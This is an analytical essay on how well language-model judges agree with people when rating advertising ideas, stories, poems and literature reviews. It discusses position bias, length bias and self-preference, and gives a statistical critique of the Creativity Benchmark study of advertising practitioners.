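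In the second, 800 participants saw adverts based on one of four principles of persuasion. The AI versions won 59.1% of the time overall, even though participants who correctly identified an advert as AI-made were 21.2 percentage points less likely to choose it. The AI did best with appeals to authority (63.0%) and to what other people do (62.5%).

The second study's adverts combined words and pictures, so it didn't measure the quality of the copy alone. The approach to persuasion also changed between the studies, so the rise from 51% to 59% doesn't show that the models became better copywriters. Still, the result fits Zhang and Gosline's 2023 experiment, in which GPT-4's advertising text also did better than professionals' in a blind test.

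Hartnett and Kennedy's study of television adverts tested marketers but not shoppers, and the human judges in *Creativity Benchmark* were all practitioners. Neither study had copywriters and the public judge the same adverts, so it isn't known whether they disagree about marketing copy as experts and lay readers do about literary writing, or by how much.

The result may be different for copywriters. They have to write for people who are barely paying attention, whereas creative writing programmes encourage a distinctive voice, so copywriters may agree with the public about clarity more than novelists do. An idea of under 50 words also leaves little room for overwritten prose. But the gap could be wider on novelty, because copywriters have seen many more campaigns than their customers have.

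The Marlow manager could find out by having copywriters and tea buyers score the same set of ideas. She would first work out how reliable each panel's average is. If the reliabilities were 0.68 for the copywriters and 0.62 for the buyers, noise would limit the correlation between the two averages to about √(0.68 × 0.62) = 0.65, even if the panels had identical tastes.

If the correlation she finds is close to 0.65, the two groups largely agree about which ideas are better, and she can use whichever group is easier to recruit. If it is close to zero, they want different things. More ratings won't resolve that, so she will have to decide whether the campaign should please copywriters or the people who buy the tea. She would need perhaps a hundred ideas, because a correlation based on ten could be far off by chance.

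## The preferences that model judges bring with them

Suppose the Marlow manager asks a copywriter and a language model for one campaign idea each, then has a model judge choose between them. The judge picks the AI's idea, which may be better. But the judge could also have picked it because it came first in the prompt, because it was longer, because the judge is the same model that wrote it, or because it sounds like AI writing. Researchers call the first three tendencies position bias, length bias and self-preference. The fourth is a general preference for AI-written text, or AI preference for short.

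### Telling the four apart

A judge with position bias favours a text because of where it appears in the prompt. One likely cause is that most language models process a prompt from beginning to end, so the judge can take the first text into account while processing the second, but not the other way round. The bias varies with the task as well as the model. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between two product descriptions and, separately, between two scientific abstracts. Llama 3 8B chose the first description 63% of the time but the first abstract only 17%. The manager therefore can't look up a model's position bias and correct for it.

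Judging each pair in both orders reveals position bias and keeps it from favoring either writer, but can hide a real preference. In an example by Laurito and colleagues, a judge picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI's text in 90% of the remaining cases. Overall, it picks the AI's text only 58% of the time (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90).

Length bias is a tendency to prefer the longer text even when the extra words add nothing. Judges may learn it from people. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of stories that people had posted on the Reddit forum WritingPrompts. The longer story had more upvotes in 65% of pairs, so a judge could score 65% just by counting words. A judge trained on pairs like these preferred the longer story in most cases. The researchers then discarded pairs until the longer story won only half the time. The remaining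 pairs are a good test for length bias because a judge that always chose the longer story would score only 50%.

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own output more highly than the quality deserves. One possible cause is that models recognise their own writing, which earlier research mentioned by Laurito and colleagues suggests they can do to some extent. Another is familiarity, since a model tends to assign a higher probability to its own phrasing than to that of others. To isolate self-preference, a researcher needs at least two models that each write ideas and judge both sets. If both judges prefer model A's ideas, A may just be the better writer, but if each prefers its own, at least one of them is biased.

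Model judges' preference for AI-written text extends to text by other models. Language models learn from similar data and human feedback, so they may acquire similar ideas of good prose. Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which AI-written prose makes a model view whatever the prose describes more favourably. Model judges may all share the preference, so testing whether it is a bias means having people judge the same pairs without knowing which text is AI-written. The result may depend on who the people are, as it did with the imitations of famous authors.

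### Product descriptions

Laurito and colleagues took 109 products from a shopping site. GPT-4 reduced each original description to a list of facts, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a new description from the list. A model judge then had to recommend one of two products to a client, one with the original description and the other with the AI's. Both were the same product, so only the descriptions could make a difference. The table shows how often each judge chose the AI's description. The last row shows the results for research assistants who judged blind, excluding cases in which they had no preference.

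| Judge | GPT-3.5's description | GPT-4's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 88% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 79% | 95% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64% | 89% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 64% | 83% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 52% | 53% |
| Research assistants | 34% | 30% |

Self-preference explains little of this. GPT-3.5 chose its own descriptions more often than GPT-4 did, but GPT-4 chose GPT-4's descriptions no more often than GPT-3.5 did. Mixtral had the strongest preference for AI-written text, though it had written none of the descriptions. A general preference for AI-written text fits the results better, because most of the models leaned heavily towards it while the people leaned towards the human-written text.

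The human figures are the least secure part of the study. They come from a small sample of research assistants instead of shoppers, and Laurito and colleagues call them preliminary. The reported figure of 83% for how often Llama 3 70B picked the first product is also puzzling, because it can't describe the comparisons in which the model chose GPT-4's text 89% of the time. Every pair was shown in both orders, so the model would have had to pick the first product both times in at least 66% of pairs. Those choices would be split evenly between the two descriptions, so it could have chosen the AI's description at most 67% of the time overall.

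The results for abstracts were less clear. GPT-4 chose its own abstracts 77% of the time, but the research assistants chose them 65% of the time, so GPT-4 may have written better abstracts than the scientists. Models also don't always prefer AI-written text. Those in Haverals and Martin's experiment showed no preference for GPT-4's unlabelled versions of Queneau's passages, perhaps because ordinary polish helps less when the task is to match an odd style.

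### Stories and predictability

A newer study found that a model judge preferred AI-written fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts with 100 by five language models. People and a model judge rated the stories blind on 11 qualities. For creativity, people gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. The judge's averages were 4.90 for the human stories and 5.00 for the AI stories. It scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities, and on six of them it gave every AI story full marks.

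Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the judge gave full marks to the work of five different models, which looks more like a preference for AI writing. The human raters also scored the AI stories slightly higher on average for ten of the 11 qualities, and slightly favoured the human stories only for surprise. The judge therefore mostly exaggerated a small difference. A manager also couldn't use its scores to find out which model writes best, because all five got full marks.

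The study offers a clue to the cause. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and perplexity measures how unexpected the whole text is to that model. If the N tokens have probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If every token in a text had a probability of 1/20, its perplexity would be 20. The judge tended to give stories with higher perplexity lower scores on all 11 qualities. The correlation was moderate for originality and novelty, so the judge tended to rate stories that were more predictable to it as more original.

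Text written by a language model is usually more predictable to other language models, which could explain why model judges prefer AI writing, and also why they prefer their own. But AI stories may have other features that raise their scores, and a correlation between predictability and score can't separate these effects. Researchers could test the explanation by rewording a story to change its perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to the judge), keeping the plot and length the same, and checking whether the score changes too.

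### A judge that put people eighth

Experts and a model judge disagreed even more sharply about reviews of scientific literature. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared anonymous drafts on topics they knew, written by people and by nine AI systems, and gave about 3,000 verdicts. The AI draft won 208 of the 904 times (23%) that researchers chose a clear winner between a human draft and an AI draft. Qwen3 235B then judged 500 of the researchers' comparisons. The table shows the ratings for overall usefulness, with ranks in brackets.

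| Writer | Experts | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1669 (1) | 310 (8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 (2) | 2490 (1) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 (3) | 2096 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 (4) | 1068 (4) |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 (5) | 1370 (3) |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 (6) | 761 (6) |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 (7) | 923 (5) |
| Grok 4 | 799 (8) | 521 (7) |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 (9) | 251 (9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 (10) | 165 (10) |

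The judge's 2,180-point gap between GPT-5.2 and people is too large to take literally. On the usual scale, it means odds of about 280,000 to one, which 500 comparisons can't establish. The ranks are more informative. The two rankings in the table correlate at 0.64 across all ten writers and at 0.97 without the human drafts. (The paper reports 0.467 for all ten, perhaps because it uses only the expert votes on the 500 comparisons.) So the judge ranked the AI systems almost exactly as the experts did, but ranked the human drafts very differently.

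Only two neighbouring pairs of AI systems changed places. Qwen Deep Research overtook Claude Opus 4.5, and Qwen3 235B overtook OpenAI Deep Research. Both changes helped a Qwen system, as we would expect if a Qwen judge favoured its own family. But the experts had rated the two systems in each pair nearly equally, so this is weak evidence of self-preference.

Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. The experts had a guide that gave good and bad examples and warned them against being won over by fluent prose, and they could look up the papers that a draft cited. The judge's prompt contained only the questions and the drafts. On overall usefulness, Qwen agreed with a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, in about 75% of cases, but with the experts in only 61%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the two judges share preferences that experts don't have.

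The same judge might do quite well at choosing which model the Marlow manager should pay for, yet mislead her about whether any of those models writes better than her copywriter.

### Where judges and people agree

The studies most favourable to model judges compared human writing only with human writing, or AI writing only with AI writing. They show how well a model can judge when it isn't choosing between the two, but they couldn't have detected a preference for AI writing.

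Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge without special training on LitBench's 2,480 length-balanced pairs of human-written stories, picking the story with more upvotes 73% of the time. Early posts collect more votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the later story had won. The 73% still measures agreement with voters on one forum, where the winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke, and no expert judged the pairs.

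Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, used 30 poems from the magazine *Poetry*, 30 from smaller magazines and 30 from a beginners' forum. They borrowed from Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique but used place of publication, rather than an expert panel, as the measure of quality. Claude 3 Opus repeatedly ranked the poems in sets of 15, and its combined ranking for quality correlated at 0.87 with place of publication. In an earlier study of the same poems, non-experts tended to get the order backwards, with a correlation of −0.33.

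The 0.87 probably overstates how well the model judges poems. The prompt asked for a list with each poem's author and title, so the model apparently saw the names, and a well-known name is a strong clue to a poem's quality. When models sorted poems one at a time, with a prompt that didn't ask for names, the correlations were 0.57 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.62 for GPT-4o, still much better than the non-experts' results. But poems from a leading magazine and a beginners' forum differ greatly in quality, which makes them easier to sort, and the models may have seen some of the magazine's poems in training.

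In *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence* (Addis, Attanasi and colleagues, 2026), four expert judges had scored drawings, mathematical solutions and short texts by people in the creative industries, about ten of each. ChatGPT scored every work 20 times in separate sessions. The panel's reliability stayed within the usual range when ChatGPT was added, even with the least consistent of the 20 runs. Agreement was lowest for the texts, as it tends to be among people. ChatGPT also gave systematically higher scores than the experts, which wouldn't affect a ranking but would let more works past a fixed pass mark.

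Adding a judge to a panel is an easy test to pass, because the panel's reliability can stay high even if the new judge agrees poorly with the others. Suppose four judges' scores correlate at 0.50 with one another, which gives their average a reliability of 0.80 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Adding a fifth judge whose scores correlate with theirs at only 0.25 would lower the reliability to 0.77, a drop that is easy to miss. Replacing one of the four with that judge would lower it to 0.71. Addis and colleagues report that replacing a human judge with ChatGPT didn't reduce reliability either. That is better evidence, but with only ten works per task, the result could easily be due to chance.

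*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) provides the firmest comparison with crowd raters. In the study, two fairly small models scored 1,600 machine-written news summaries. The table shows agreement with the middle score of three experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The last column compares each expert with the other two.

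| Quality | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd raters | Another expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 | 0.57 |

On the first three qualities, both models came much closer to the experts than the crowd did, which shows that the earlier result for model judges holds for more than one model. The summaries and ratings appear to be the ones Narayanan used, so this doesn't independently confirm that crowds and experts differ.

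The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency, but the models usually scored them lower. Haldar and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because they instructed the models to penalise formatting problems, and the summaries were all in lower case. The models' unrounded scores still had weak positive rank correlations with the experts' scores, of 0.25 and 0.30.

A model can judge poorly even when all the work comes from one kind of writer. On the human stories alone, Tutone and colleagues' model judge had a rank correlation with people's judgements of only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. None of these studies had advertising practitioners judge campaign ideas, but the next section covers one that did.

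### Do stronger models close the gap?

Stronger models often agree more with people. On LitBench, small open models picked the winning story 56% to 60% of the time, while larger commercial models mostly scored in the 70s. Zhao and colleagues also found large differences between models on literature reviews. The table shows the correlation between each judge's ranking of the ten writers and the experts' ranking. For the last column, the judge also saw examples of expert verdicts.

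| Judge | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.467 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.636 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | 0.952 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | 0.976 |

However, a judge can correlate highly with experts and still prefer AI writing. If it ranked the nine AI systems in the experts' order but moved people from first place to sixth, the correlation would still be 0.82. So even Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlation of 0.809 doesn't show that it treated human drafts fairly. In Laurito and colleagues' older experiment, the larger Qwen model had a much stronger AI preference than the smaller one, choosing GPT-4's descriptions 83% of the time compared with 53%. Researchers need to measure both quality of judgement and AI preference, because improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other.

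The newest evidence, on research proposals, is contradictory. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. Agreement with the experts rose with the strength of the model, and the weakest of the five model judges, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 0.43.

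This could be the human-ceiling trap again. If Liu and colleagues compared the judge with the average of the three experts, an equally good fourth expert would have scored about 0.67, higher than the judge's 0.59. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, had also written all 72 ideas, guided by different systems. If it favours its own work, it could have raised every idea's score equally, which wouldn't change the correlation.

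Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) got a less encouraging result in *TASTE*, which used 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

The two studies are easier to compare if correlations are converted into the probability that two judges put a random pair of items in the same order. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r corresponds to a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The 0.59 in *InsightPro* corresponds to about 70% of pairs, and the experts' 0.57 to 69%. So the model did as well as the experts in *InsightPro* and 17 percentage points worse in the other study.

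Chance may account for some of this, because 92 pairs give a margin of error of about ten points. The pairs could also have been closer in quality than random pairs of the 72 ideas. But newer models didn't beat 60%, as they should have if greater general ability reliably produced better judgement of research.

### Teaching a judge

A judge can also improve by learning from the verdicts of the people it should match. Fein and colleagues trained Llama 8B on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories. They had the model give each story a score, r, and adjusted it to make this quantity as small as possible across all the pairs:

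loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r_winner − r_loser)))

The part inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability that the winner wins. If the model scores the winner one point above the loser, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the winner one point below, the loss is 1.31. This version computes a score from the text, so it can score stories that were not in its training data, whereas the version for leaderboards gives each competitor a fixed score.

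The trained judge agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs, five percentage points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another trained judge, which replied only "A" or "B", did almost as well. But when Fein and colleagues trained a judge to give reasons first, agreement fell to 72%. That judge learned from reasons written by GPT-4.1, so the result doesn't show whether experts' reasons would have helped.

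The judge's training carried over only partly to AI writing. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained judge selected the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd raters preferred the "best" story to the "worst" 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin between the best and worst of 64 stories, but individual readers are hard to predict. If two raters agree on only 55% of pairs, as general readers did about the literary imitations, even a judge who always sided with the majority would match only about 66% of their votes.

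Showing a judge examples takes less data than training it. Zhao and colleagues gave their judge up to six earlier comparisons with the experts' verdicts, chosen for their similarity to the new pair in structure or topic, and up to three research suggestions from human drafts. The correlations rose for all four models in the table above. Qwen's rose to 0.792, compared with 0.634 when the examples were chosen at random.

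With ten writers, a correlation of 0.976 means that people ranked no lower than second, so the examples must have nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for AI writing in this ranking. But they may have done so by teaching it what human drafts look like, since human drafts usually won in the experts' verdicts and were the source of all the sample research suggestions. Qwen's correlation rose most on the quality of research suggestions, from 0.430 to 0.842. The improvement carried over to subfields that the researchers had held back, but these involved the same ten writers.

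A judge can also use a single good text as a reference. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that applies the Torrance Test of Creative Writing by comparing each story with a reference story. Its choices matched human assessments on 75% of pairs. The method fails if the reference is far better than all the candidates, because they may all get the lowest mark. The Marlow manager, for example, would learn little from comparing 20 rough ideas with the most famous tea campaign of the last 50 years.

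She could give the judge some of her copywriters' past verdicts instead. If copywriters' ideas won most of those comparisons, she should add some that an AI idea won, so that the judge can't succeed just by picking the human idea. She could then test it on new pairs of both kinds, written by a copywriter and a model whose work wasn't in the examples.

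## Advertising practitioners and model judges on the same 11,012 pairs

*Creativity Benchmark* comes closer than any of these studies to the Marlow manager's problem. Bhat and colleagues had 678 people, nearly all from advertising and marketing, choose between AI-written ideas for real brands. Three language models then judged the same 11,012 pairs. The judges' rankings of the models that wrote the ideas matched the practitioners' ranking so poorly that Bhat and colleagues say model judges "must not substitute for expert review". The evidence doesn't support so firm a conclusion, mainly because the practitioners' own ranking is very uncertain.

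### What the practitioners judged

Sixteen models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3, answered three briefs for each of 100 brands. An Insight was a surprising observation of under 10 words that a strategist could build on. An Idea, the brief the Marlow manager gave her model, was a campaign idea of under 50 words that could run in any channel. A Wild Idea, also under 50 words, was something "no traditional agency would dare present". Layout and length sway votes in public arenas, but they could make little difference here because every model had instructions to reply in one plain sentence without formatting or explanation.

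The voting took four weeks from 10 June 2025, according to *World’s first LLM benchmark for creativity finds AI tools are more similar* (2025), from the authors' company, Springboards. Strategists and planners were the largest group of voters, and the others included marketers, copywriters, art directors and account managers. Most of the votes came from people aged 25 to 54. A few voters worked outside the industry, but leaving them out barely changed the ranking. Voters picked the response they would choose in a real review, without a rubric or a definition of creativity. They cast about 16 votes each on average.

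### Sixteen models in a narrow band

DeepSeek Chat had the highest Bradley–Terry score, at 0.18, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the study's historical baseline, had the lowest, at −0.27. This gap of 0.45 corresponds to a win rate of about 61% for the best model against the worst. The ranking also varied by brief. DeepSeek Chat led on Ideas, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on Wild Ideas but was comparatively weak on Insights.

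Bhat and colleagues take the narrow gap to mean that the models are about equally good, and advise agencies to choose between them on cost, speed and fit with their workflow. But the gap would also be narrow if practitioners disagreed about which model was better. If 55% of them always preferred model A's ideas and 45% always preferred model B's, model A would win 55% of the votes even though no voter thought the two were close.

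Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how often two practitioners chose the same idea from the same pair. Bhat and colleagues break the votes down by gender, age and country but give no figure for agreement. The design made agreement hard to measure because it spread the votes over so many pairs. If each model wrote one response per brief, 100 brands, three briefs and 120 pairings of models make 36,000 possible comparisons, and the votes covered less than a third of them. Still, random assignment would have sent about 1,400 pairs to two or more voters, enough for a decent estimate.

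### Three judges and three prompts

The model judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each saw every pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counted as a tie. Bhat and colleagues repeated the whole exercise with three sets of instructions:

- **Creative Strategist** asks for ideas that are unique, unexpected and unforgettable, and warns against rewarding safe work. In practice, the judges using it favoured a single clear idea, a confident tone and a simple structure. The prompt mentions neither confidence nor structure.
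- **Surprising Ideas** is two sentences long and asks for originality. Judges using it rewarded contrarian ideas and tolerated rough phrasing, as long as the idea stayed on brief.
- **EQ Benchmark** adapts a rubric for fiction. Bhat and colleagues describe it as balancing creativity and craft, but its criteria include authentic characters, a coherent plot and atmosphere, which are odd things to look for in an insight of under 10 words.

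All three versions ended by asking which response better answered the brief, so no model judge had quite the same task as the practitioners, who chose without being given criteria.

The table shows the rank correlation between each judge's ordering of the 16 models and the practitioners' ordering for the same brief.

| Prompt | Brief | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
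| Creative Strategist | Ideas | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Creative Strategist | Wild Ideas | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Creative Strategist | Insights | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Surprising Ideas | Ideas | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Surprising Ideas | Wild Ideas | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Surprising Ideas | Insights | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| EQ Benchmark | Ideas | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| EQ Benchmark | Wild Ideas | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
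| EQ Benchmark | Insights | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The median correlation is 0.33. Averages varied a good deal by judge (0.43 for Claude, 0.38 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Gemini) and by brief (0.46 for Wild Ideas, 0.33 for Ideas and 0.24 for Insights). They varied much less by prompt (0.35, 0.31 and, for the prompt written for fiction, 0.37). Bhat and colleagues say that a change of rubric "materially re-orders systems", but they also call the orderings under the three prompts broadly similar. The averages fit the second description better, although some individual results changed a lot. For example, GPT-4o's correlation on Insights rose from 0.17 to 0.52 with the fiction prompt.

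Several model judges ranked o3 near the top, while the practitioners ranked it near the middle. But American practitioners liked o3 best, so some of the profession may share the judges' taste. The ideas that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged included their own. Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed most with the practitioners on average, wasn't a contestant, though two earlier Claude models were. Self-preference might explain part of the difference in agreement, but Bhat and colleagues don't test for it.

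Bhat and colleagues' online summary says the model judges were "5–10× more confident than humans". The judges could reply only with X, Y or a tie, and never stated how confident they were, so the figure probably refers to the gaps between the scores of the models being compared, which were much wider with model judges than with human ones. Wider gaps needn't mean overconfidence, because the different tastes of 678 people partly cancel out, while a single judge applies the same preferences to every pair.

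### The case against model judges, premise by premise

Bhat and colleagues' argument seems to run as follows:

1. Practitioners are the right people to say which marketing ideas are good.
2. Their votes show how the 16 models really rank.
3. A judge that could replace them would put the models in nearly the same order.
4. None of the three judges did so under any of the three prompts.
5. Other model judges would do no better.

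The low correlations are an observation, but the study doesn't fully support any of the other premises.

### How uncertain is the practitioners' ranking?

Bhat and colleagues warn that subgroup rankings may be unstable but don't estimate by how much. The estimates below are rough calculations from their published figures.

Each vote involves two of the 16 models, so each model appears in about 1,380 votes (11,012 × 2 / 16), or about 460 per brief. When two models are evenly matched, a win rate based on 460 votes has a standard error of 0.5/√460 = 0.023. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 0.04 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so a model's score for one brief has a standard error of about 4 × 0.023 = 0.09. Pooling the three briefs reduces this to about 0.05. The error shrinks with more comparisons, which is why *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*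 (2021) recommends shorter intervals for competitors that have played more often. If the 11,012 votes include draws and skips, all these errors are somewhat larger.

An error of 0.09 is large compared with the differences between the models. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 3.5 standard deviations above the lowest, so 16 identical models would show a gap of about 0.32 on a single brief by chance. Bhat and colleagues say the gap for a brief rarely exceeds 0.3. Taken literally, that would mean the three separate rankings contain no information about which model is better.

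The figure of 0.3 can't be right for every brief, though. The pooled gap between DeepSeek Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo should be roughly the average of their gaps on the three briefs, so at least one of those must be about 0.45 or more. Perhaps the 0.3 figure excludes the weakest model. Either way, the pooled ranking is much more reliable than the separate rankings for each brief, because the observed gap is 0.45 and chance alone would produce only about 0.18. The table of 27 correlations uses the separate rankings.

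### The best score a perfect judge could get

Noise in the votes limits how well any judge can do. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the highest correlation that a perfect predictor can expect to reach with noisy human ratings:

cap = √(true variance / observed variance)

If the gap on a brief is 0.45, the standard deviation of the observed scores is about 0.45/3.53 = 0.127, and their variance is 0.0163. Noise contributes 0.09² = 0.0081, or about half of that variance, so the cap is √0.5 = 0.71.

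This is a little too low, because the judges saw the same pairs as the practitioners. If a model happened to write unusually good ideas for those pairs, a good judge would notice, just as the practitioners did. No judge can predict the part of a vote that depends on which practitioner cast it. If two practitioners choose the same idea with probability a, that part makes up a share 2(1 − a) of the noise calculated above. The agreement figure is missing, so the table shows the cap for several levels of agreement.

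| Two practitioners agree on | Cap if the gap is 0.30 | Cap if the gap is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 0 | 0.71 |
| 60% of pairs | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 70% of pairs | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Cumlin also shows that the square of the cap estimates how well two similar panels would agree. With a gap of 0.45, a second panel of 678 practitioners voting on the same pairs would produce a ranking that correlates with the first at 0.50 to 0.70. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.60 to 0.63 on Wild Ideas, about as high as a second panel would, but most of the other results fall well short. With a gap of 0.30, the second panel would reach 0.33 at best, as did the typical model judge.

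Bhat and colleagues could narrow this down by splitting their votes at random into two halves and ranking the models separately from each. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check on where to place an advert inside a chatbot's answer. The reliability of people's overall preferences was 0.975 when the advert had a sponsorship label and 0.966 when it didn't. That ranking covered only four positions, so the figure for 16 similar models would almost certainly be lower. The study also shows that reliable human votes don't guarantee good results for model judges. Eight recent models' preferences differed systematically from people's, and even the most consistent reversed about a quarter of their verdicts when the two versions swapped places.

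### Sixteen models are few

A correlation based on 16 models is imprecise, even if the votes behind it are precise. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.7 for the median correlation of 0.33, and about 0.2 to 0.86 for the best result, 0.63. Only five of the 27 correlations exceed 0.50, which is roughly the threshold for statistical significance in a single test.

GPT-3.5 Turbo may also account for some of the agreement, because both the practitioners and the judges tended to rank it near the bottom. Two otherwise unrelated rankings that both put it last correlate at 0.18 on average, so a judge could reach about half the median correlation just by ranking the oldest model last.

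Nine times as many votes, about 100,000, would cut the error in each model's score to 0.03. But getting an interval of about 0.2 on either side of the median correlation would require around 80 models, however many people voted.

### Ranking models and choosing ideas

Bhat and colleagues advise agencies to "use models for volume, humans for selection". Selection means choosing between ideas, but they report only how well the judges ranked the models. It would be more useful to report how often a judge picked the same idea as the practitioner who saw the same pair, and the same data could measure this much more precisely. With 11,012 pairs, the margin of error would be only about one percentage point, or slightly more after removing draws and ties.

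Agreement on pairs can't be inferred from the rankings. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges compared 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a kappa of only 0.30 with the voters on individual pairs, yet its ranking of the nine chatbots correlated with theirs at 0.97. The chatbots differed more clearly than the idea-writing models in *Creativity Benchmark* did, and voters significantly preferred one chatbot in 23 of the 33 pairings studied. A judge could therefore make many mistakes on individual pairs and still rank the chatbots much as the voters did, whereas a few mistakes would be enough to reorder the idea-writing models.

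For the Marlow manager, a poor ranking of models isn't a good enough reason to stop using a judge to sort ideas, and it isn't a reason to trust the judge either. If practitioners agree with one another on 70% of pairs and the judge agrees with them on 52%, Bhat and colleagues' advice is right. If both figures are 60%, the judge predicts a practitioner's pick as well as another randomly chosen practitioner would.

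### Do three judges represent the rest?

Han and Kim also show how much can depend on the choice of judge, with correlations ranging from 0.22 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.97 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. A researcher who tested only one model could have dismissed or recommended model judges depending on which one they chose. Larger models did not always score higher, since Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both scored 0.78, below the cheaper Haiku. The models judged general chatbot answers rather than marketing ideas, so the high scores may not carry over to marketing.

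The three judges in *Creativity Benchmark* date from between November 2024 and May 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Some recent judges agree better with experts on other kinds of text, as the previous section described, but none of those tests used campaign ideas. Bhat and colleagues also didn't show their judges any examples of practitioners' choices, though similar examples greatly improved the judging of literature reviews. They did show that three ordinary models with short prompts were poor stand-ins for this panel at ranking these 16 models. That is a useful warning against trusting a judge that was set up quickly, but it doesn't show that model judges in general can't replace people.

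### Standard creativity tests

Bhat and colleagues also gave the 16 models tasks adapted from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which psychologists use on people. The models listed uses for a bicycle inner tube, imagined a world in which rain fell upwards, wrote stories, and proposed practical inventions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as originality and elaboration.

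The scores correlated weakly or not at all with the practitioners' pooled ranking. For originality, the correlations were 0.33 for the uses and improvements, 0.13 for the imagined worlds, 0.20 for the stories and 0.32 for the inventions. For flexibility and elaboration, they were all close to zero or slightly negative. Some scales couldn't separate the models at all. All 16 models averaged 5 out of 5 for fluency on the first task, because the top score required only nine ideas.

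Bhat and colleagues conclude that success on general creativity tests doesn't transfer directly to marketing. That may be true, but no person scored the test answers. GPT-4o gave o3 the highest originality scores on three of the four tasks, and the model judges also favoured o3 on the marketing briefs. The weak correlations could therefore reflect the same disagreement between model judges and practitioners, rather than a difference between general creative tasks and marketing. If model judges are as unreliable as the rest of the study suggests, the test answers need human scores before the correlations can show anything about the tests.

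### The people who didn't vote

The study had no group of ordinary consumers, so it can't show whether the practitioners or the model judges were closer to the public. If consumers had agreed with the model judges, the low correlations would have suggested that practitioners have unusual taste. Consumers might also have had firm views about a tea brand, such as Four O'Clock or The Other Cup, but no consistent preference among the models being judged. In Narayanan's analysis of news summaries, the crowd's scores varied with the article, and the system that wrote the summary explained only about 1% of the variation, no more than chance would produce. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores.

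The practitioners were volunteers, mostly from the United States, Britain and Australia. Americans preferred o3, while practitioners from the other two countries preferred DeepSeek Chat. Springboards suggests that cultural differences explain this, but chance could too. If a country supplied a third of the votes, its scores would be as uncertain as those for a single brief.

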